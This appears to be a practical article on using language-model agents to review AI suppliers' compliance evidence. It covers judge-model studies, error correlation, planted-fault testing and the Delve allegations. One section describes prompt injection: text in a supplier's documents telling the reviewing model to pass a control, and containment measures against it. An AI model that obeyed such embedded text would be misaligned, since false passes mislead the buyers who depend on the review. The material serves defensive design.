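The excerpts also weren't written to fool a language model. A developer who knows that a model will judge its documentation can try several versions on a similar model and submit the one that scores best. Marino and colleagues recognise this risk but didn't test it. They used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may match the experts more closely, but a higher score on these excerpts wouldn't remove the test's limitations.

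### Rating a supplier's answers

Security questionnaires raise a similar problem, because the person answering usually wants to pass. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), Pinto, Labaki and Miani wrote 18 questions and answers for an invented technology supplier. Each question covers one security control recommended by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), such as keeping an inventory of software or testing backups. Most of the answers are positive, like those in the real assessments the researchers had studied.

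Fifty people and five language models rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The models' average rating was 1.94, and the people's was 3.60. The 32 people in senior or expert positions rated the risk higher still, at 3.87 on average. The people and the models still ranked the answers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. The study can't establish this, because the supplier is invented and nobody knows its true risk. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security, and they all rated the same 18 answers. Their ratings varied so widely that one person's rating could easily have been two or three points from the average. The study does show that the same number means different things coming from a person and from a model.

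This would cause trouble if the retailer used a fixed threshold, such as sending every answer rated 3 or more to a specialist.

| Who rates the answers | Answers sent to the specialist, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 17 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 |

A threshold that suits human raters would let most of the answers through if a model rated them. It would be safer for the specialist to review the answers in the model's ranked order, starting with the riskiest. The retailer could also set a separate threshold for each model after comparing its ratings with a specialist's.

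One answer shows how reassuring wording can obscure a risk. The supplier says that its software inventory is "well-established and effectively maintained" and ensures "comprehensive control", but also that it covers only about 85% of the company's software. An attacker needs only one forgotten program, so the missing 15% matters more than the supplier's praise for its inventory. People gave this answer an average risk score of 5.5, their highest for any answer. Gemini gave it 5.8, but Claude gave it 3.2.

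Most of the other answers contain no such clue. They state, without evidence, that a process exists and that someone reviews it regularly. The gap may exist because people discount a supplier's claims about itself more than models do. The researchers didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by giving people and models the same answers with and without supporting records.

### Scoring 50 models for three dollars

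It is easier to judge whether a document covers a topic than whether what it says is true. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents software that searches the web for public documentation about a model and scores how complete it is. For each item on a list, such as resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), three language models read the search results and decide by majority vote whether the item is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".

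The software scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. At that price, which no team of people could match, someone could repeat the scoring every week and notice when a developer removes a section or releases a new version without updating the card.

Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing the models' scores with a person's. Voting can correct one model's misreading, but all three models use the same search results, so if the search misses a safety report, they will all mark the item as absent. The models also can't determine whether a detailed claim is true.

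There is also no label for items that don't apply, only the three labels. Deceptive behaviour caused the largest loss, 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models. The list includes vision models, and a test of deception may make little sense for some of them. The total therefore probably includes both real gaps and questions the developer had no reason to answer.

The choice of items also makes a large difference to the score. xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas, one of the highest scores, but at about the same time Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100 in their Transparency Index. Almost half of the Atlas's points are for safety tests and serious risks, while the Index covers much more about how a company builds its models and what happens after release. Either score alone would give a very misleading idea of how open xAI is.

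The Atlas's approach would work well for the retailer as a first search. Software could find every passage in a 200-page system card that might concern prompt injection, and a person could then read them. A label of "absent" should mean only that the search found nothing.

### When models judge writing quality

Human and model judges can disagree about which text is better. To test AdaQE-CG, Zhang and colleagues had two language models and two groups of students compare its data cards, which document datasets, with cards written by people.

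| Judge | Human-written data cards | AdaQE-CG's data cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| First group of students | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second group of students | 3.70 | 2.74 |

Both models preferred the machine-written cards, while both groups of students preferred the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that the students may have cared more about explanation and practical use. The models may also favour text that resembles their own. The students judged only 50 data cards and weren't security specialists, so their preference doesn't show which cards are more accurate. But a supplier that uses a model to answer a questionnaire could have an advantage when another model scores the answers.

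Using several judges doesn't guarantee a better result. In the MetaGAI tests, scores from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three judges, were almost unrelated to those of one of the human raters. Averaging its scores with those of the other two judges would make the final score noisier.

Models seem to do better when they apply specific criteria. In the AI Act challenge, GPT-5.4 decided whether each answer met the criteria set for it, such as stating both the probability and the severity of harm in a definition of risk. A person reviewed 50 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. For two of the 50, GPT-5.4 gave the opposite decision on a repeat run, so the agreement could have been 48 out of 50. The question-writers had also adjusted their criteria while watching GPT-5.4 apply them, so another model might apply them less reliably.

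The retailer could use this method for its own questionnaire by asking the model whether an answer on prompt injection states the version tested, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. A model can find these facts, and a person can check them in a minute. A model asked to rate the same answer from 1 to 5 is more likely to judge the writing.

### Valid-AI-ted

The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted service uses a language model to score the self-assessment questionnaires that providers submit to the Alliance's public registry. Providers receive a score and feedback, and those that pass can display a badge. When the service launched, Alliance members could revise and resubmit their answers as many times as they liked.

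There is a good case for scoring self-assessments with language models. Before automated scoring, a provider could list a self-assessment full of one-word answers, and buyers had to read hundreds of entries to notice. A model can read the whole form in minutes and apply the same instructions to every provider, whereas human reviewers get tired and have different standards. Quick feedback also helps small companies that can't afford a consultant.

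A provider can improve the wording of an answer without improving the control it describes. Suppose the question is whether someone reviews access to customers' prompts, and the provider answers "Yes". When told to add detail, the provider writes, "The security team reviews access every quarter under a documented procedure and removes unnecessary permissions within five days." This answer should score higher, but the same employees may still have the same access.

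Better wording still has some value, because the retailer can check a specific statement and the provider will find a false one harder to excuse. So the objection applies mainly to buyers who see the badge and never read the answers.

Unlimited attempts add a second problem if the model's scores vary. Suppose random variation in the score gives a weak assessment a 20% chance of passing each time. If the attempts were independent, a provider that submitted it unchanged five times would have a 67% chance of passing at least once. A model that always gave the same form the same score would prevent this, but the provider could still reword the assessment until it passed.

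The Alliance doesn't seem to have published figures on how often Valid-AI-ted's scores match an auditor's, or how often a weak assessment passes. The most useful figure would come from having auditors visit a random sample of providers that passed and check whether their controls work as described. Agreement between the model and a person scoring the same form would be easier to measure, but both scores could be based on the same false answer.

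Until such figures exist, the retailer can ask its provider for both the first version of the assessment and the version that passed. If an answer improved between the two, the retailer should ask what changed in the system and when, and request a record from that date.

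## Setting up and checking an agent-run review

The retailer can give an agent much of the work in a review if it sets the rules in advance and measures how often the agent is wrong. Suppose next year's review of the support agent covers 40 controls, such as the refund limit and the check on who sent an email. The retailer could follow this procedure.

1. Write the questions, the acceptable answers and the evidence each answer needs before the agent sees anything.
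2. Give the agent an account of its own, with read-only access to copies of the evidence.
3. Require a quotation for every answer, with the file, its version and the place in it. If the agent finds nothing to quote, it must answer "unknown".
4. Have a different model, or a person, judge whether each quotation supports the answer.
5. Repeat the run from the start, and send every disagreement to a person.
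6. Have a person check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.
7. Save the questions, evidence, model versions and both sets of answers, and name the person who accepts the result.

Read-only access keeps the agent from changing a setting while it tries to find out what the setting does, but it also keeps the agent from testing anything. To learn whether the tool runner holds a 150-euro refund, someone has to request one. An ordinary script can do this on a copy of the system with invented orders, and the agent can then read the result.

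Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the file, which catches invented quotations, but not that they answer the question. The judge in step 4 should read the question and the quotation and reach a verdict before seeing the agent's answer, because a fluent explanation is easy to accept.

The second run should start without the first run's answers and take the questions in a different order. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models judge 49 examples against criteria such as data protection and accessibility. Changing the order of the questions lowered a model's agreement with the reference answers by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models may be less sensitive to question order, but shuffling the questions takes no extra work.

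### What software can decide alone

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Find blank fields, missing documents and expired dates | Ordinary software |
| Find references to files or versions that don't exist | Ordinary software |
| List what has changed since the last review | Ordinary software |
| Find passages that bear on a question | The agent, with a person checking a sample |
| Judge whether a passage supports an answer | A different model or a person |
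| Notice that the diagram leaves out a component | Someone who knows the system |
| Accept "not applicable" as an answer | Someone who knows the system |
| Accept a remaining risk | The person who would answer for the loss |

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail checks that software can run before and after each release. One check compares a digital fingerprint of the documents the system can retrieve with the fingerprint from the last assessment. In their example, an advice chatbot's rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% after someone rebuilds its document index, but nobody reassesses the chatbot because the model hasn't changed.

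A new batch of help articles could have the same effect on the support agent. But the fingerprint changes whether someone corrects a spelling or adds a new returns policy, so the retailer can't use the check to judge whether a change matters. The software could run a fixed set of test emails after every change and alert a person only if the results get worse.

Paul and Nandy report that their checks reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit and cut the labour by about 75%. They tried the checks on only two systems, and a comparison with a manual audit can't reveal faults that both missed. Some checks also depend on a number a person had to choose, such as the share of attacks a system must resist to be "appropriately" robust. Paul and Nandy want every such number recorded with its justification so an auditor can challenge it.

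The retailer should copy their check that compares the queue of cases awaiting human review with the reviewers' capacity. If 60 disagreements arrive on a Friday afternoon, somebody will probably approve them without reading them.

### Submitted documents are untrusted input

Any of a supplier's documents could contain text that the reviewing model follows as an instruction, just as customers' emails could for the support agent. A supplier that wants to pass the review has a reason to include such text, and an honest supplier could include it unknowingly, for example in someone else's report.

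Telling the model to treat the documents only as evidence may help but can't guarantee that it will, so the retailer should limit what a misled agent can do.

- The agent that reads the documents can't send messages, browse the web or record the final result.
- Each session contains one supplier's documents, so text from one supplier can't affect another's review or extract its secrets.
- Ordinary software works out the overall result from the individual answers.
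- Any passage that appears to address the reviewer goes to a person, who opens the original file.

These limits contain the damage but don't prevent a false pass. A passage that misleads the agent could mislead it again on the second run, and could also mislead the judging model if it appears in the quotation.

### How many mistakes to expect

Suppose 4 of the 40 controls are failing, and the agent catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of sound controls. On average, the results would look like this.

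| | Agent flags it | Agent passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Sound | 36 × 0.10 = 3.6 | 32.4 | 36 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

The agent raises about seven flags, and roughly half are false. Its precision is 49% (3.4 out of 7), and its recall is 85%. If its errors are independent, it has a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of catching all four failing controls and a 48% chance of missing at least one.

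About 98% of the controls that the agent passes are sound. The figure would be 90% even if the agent passed every control without reading it, because 90% of all the controls are sound.

The flags become less useful as the system improves. With only one failing control, the agent would still raise about five flags, and about four would be false. A person who dismisses four false flags in a row may dismiss the real one too.

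### Why a second run may add little

If the retailer runs the agent twice and a person correctly settles every disagreement, a failing control gets through only when both runs miss it. How often this happens depends on whether the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two reviewers who both accept a false claim. When both have the same error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the formula becomes:

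chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Each run misses 15% of failures, so *p* is 0.15. The table still assumes that mistakes on different controls are independent and applies the same correlation to false alarms.

| Correlation between the runs' errors | Both miss a given failure | At least one of four gets through | Disagreements for a person to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 7.5 |
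| 0.3 | 6% | 22% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 30% | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 41% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 15% | 48% | 0 |

With independent errors, the second run reduces the risk from 48% to 9%. At a correlation of 0.8, it barely helps. The retailer could easily misread the last column, because two runs that rarely disagree look reliable, but they would also rarely disagree if they shared all their mistakes.

Two runs of one model share the same training, instructions and documents. Random variation may change a borderline answer, but a model that misreads "per refund" as "per order" in the first run will probably do so again in the second. A test report that nobody put in the folder will be missing from both runs.

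Most research on this problem compares different models, which should share fewer errors than two runs of the same one, but the overlap is still large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test. A standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. The test deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so models should do better on a question with a clear answer, such as whether a refund record has a date.

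Voting can even make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The retailer should send disagreements to a person instead of accepting the majority answer, because a single model that disagrees with the rest may be right.

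Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this overlap must come from events that surprised everyone. A newer model will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models.

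Models can also err in the same direction. The five models Pinto and colleagues tested consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did, so averaging the models' ratings would still have given lower ratings than the experts'.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a judge from a different developer. They used 15 open models and trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures don't come from written answers, so they are indirect evidence about an agent-run review. A lower correlation may not help much because,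 as the formula shows, the overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong. The retailer should choose the judging model mainly for its accuracy on planted faults, and treat a different developer as a small advantage.

Dussert proposes that a human needs to step in only when the judges disagree. Human review is a sound response to disagreement, but skipping it whenever the judges agree would let through every mistake they share, so the retailer also needs to check some of the passes.

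### Catching some shared errors with opposite claims

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The reviewer gives each model two claims, exactly one of which must be true, and asks about them separately. For the support agent, the claims could be:

- All 20 refunds in the sample had a supervisor's approval before payment.
- At least one of the 20 refunds did not have a supervisor's approval before payment.

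A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake. If two models each accept both, they have certainly made the same mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the test.

In the remaining errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent with each other, so a check for contradictions can't detect them. The models also had to answer yes or no with their reasoning switched off, so a current agent that reads the records carefully may contradict itself less often. The check would then find fewer errors, and a larger share of the errors it missed would be consistent ones. The check takes little enough effort to use on the most important controls, but finding no contradictions doesn't show that the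 answers are right.

### Whether models favour their own text

A judge might also pass an answer because of how it is written. Evidence is mixed on whether models rate their own text higher, but if they do, the model that wrote an answer shouldn't judge it.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model tested favoured its own image captions to some degree. Dussert cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models judging job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family, regardless of the applications' quality. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a small and inconsistent preference when models compared pieces of feedback on stories. Gemma and LLaMA judges preferred their own families' feedback by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge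 was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) offers another explanation for some of these results. It re-examines data from an earlier study of bias between AI systems and finds that the models share a preference for model-written text, but have no detectable preference for their own text in particular. If that is generally true, replacing the judge with another company's model won't remove the bias.

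The retailer can avoid much of the problem by giving the judge only the question, the refund records and the acceptable answer, which leaves little prose whose style could affect the verdict. The retailer should also remove the author's name, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote a text can bias a model's verdict in either direction.

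### Measuring the reviewer with planted faults

The retailer can't know that its agent catches 85% of failures unless it tests the agent on failures it already knows about. The simplest way is to copy the evidence folder, put faults into the copy and run the review on it as usual.

| Planted fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The answer about version 3.2 of the model comes with a test report for version 3.1 | Notice that the versions differ |
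| One of the 20 refund records shows an approval after the payment | Read all 20 records |
| The design document applies the limit to the whole order, but the configuration applies it to each refund | Compare the two files |
| The provider's retention policy is missing | Answer "unknown" |
| A policy that promises a test replaces the test result | Reject the promise as evidence |
| A harmless line in a document tells the reviewer to pass a control | Ignore the line and report it |

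The folder should also include controls that are sound but have unusual evidence, such as an approval from a supervisor who has since changed her surname. Without them, an agent that flagged everything would look perfect, because the test would measure recall but reveal little about false alarms.

Someone other than the person who wrote the agent's instructions should choose the faults, preferably from things that have gone wrong before, because easy faults inflate the score. The retailer should also report results for each kind of fault, since an agent that finds every missing document but only half of the contradictions could score 75% overall.

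A small test gives only a rough estimate of the agent's catch rate. If the agent catches 17 of 20 planted faults, its score is 85%, but its true rate for similar faults could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. If it catches 85 of 100, the range narrows to between 77% and 91%. The retailer can reach 100 faults by running the review on several copies with different faults in each. The faults need to differ in substance, since 100 wrong version numbers would test only one skill.

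Measured recall also gives a rough estimate of how many failures the agent missed. Suppose that, over several reviews, people confirm that 17 of the failures the agent flagged are real. At 85% recall, there were probably about 20 real failures in total, so the agent missed about three. The estimate will be too low if real failures are harder to find than planted ones.

The retailer should test its people in the same way, by planting a few faults among the passes that a person checks. If the person approves them, the human check isn't working. Afterwards, the retailer has to remove every planted fault from the records, or next year's agent may report a made-up refund problem as real.

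A person also needs to check a sample of the agent's real passes, because planted faults only cover the kinds of fault someone has thought of. But a small sample will probably miss a mistake if there is only one. If the agent has passed 33 controls and one of them is actually failing, a person who checks ten at random has only a 30% chance of picking it. So a person should check every must-pass control in each review and choose the random sample from the rest. The samples become more informative as reviews accumulate. If a person checks 60 random passes over six reviews and finds no mistakes, the true rate of wrong passes is probably below about 5%.

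A person can check all seven flags. In a larger review, they could check a sample to see whether the agent still raises false alarms as often as it did in the test.

### The allegations against Delve

The accusations against Delve, an American startup that sold automated compliance work, show what buyers could lose if nobody independently checks such work. Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through security certification in days instead of weeks or months. Its products included help with SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. Many large customers ask for one before they buy.

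On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve of faking compliance. According to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., the writer alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that auditors approved reports without proper checks. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet were nearly identical.

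Delve denied the main claims two days later. It said compliance platforms commonly use a fixed set of controls, so reports are bound to overlap, and that its templates were starting points for customers to review and change. It also said customers could choose their own auditor or use an independent, accredited firm from its network. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. By then, Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

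None of the three publications presents the allegations as proven, and Sherry notes speculation that the anonymous author has links to a competitor. But Wispr Flow, which had used Delve, said its internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation". Another customer, Bland, hired an independent auditor as a precaution.

The case is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI agents, because DeepDelver alleges that the product hardly used AI and relied on ready-made templates and forms. It is more relevant to the question of who checks the result. A buyer reading one of the reports would have seen a professional document with an auditor's opinion and could not have known whether hundreds of other companies had almost the same one.

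American accountants have since tightened their own checks, though their guidance doesn't name Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that SOC 2 audits don't meet professional standards if they ignore each client's risks and so end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A single file often isn't enough to reveal this, so when there are signs of trouble, the accountants who review an audit firm's work should compare several of its SOC 2 audits, often about five.

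The retailer can do a smaller version of this by comparing the reports of any two suppliers that used the same auditor. Identical descriptions of the controls may be innocent, as Delve argued, but two companies should not have identical test results. The retailer can also compare each supplier's report with the previous year's.

Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence is at risk when the company selling the compliance software sets the audit fee, imposes the deadline or makes the auditor pay for access to evidence. The retailer should ask its supplier who chose the auditor, who set the fee and whether the auditor could collect evidence without going through the software.

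The same questions apply to the retailer's own agent. If one team writes the agent's instructions, picks the evidence folder, plants the faults and signs the result, that team can produce a misleadingly clean report without intending to. Someone with no stake in the launch date should choose the planted faults and the sample of passes.
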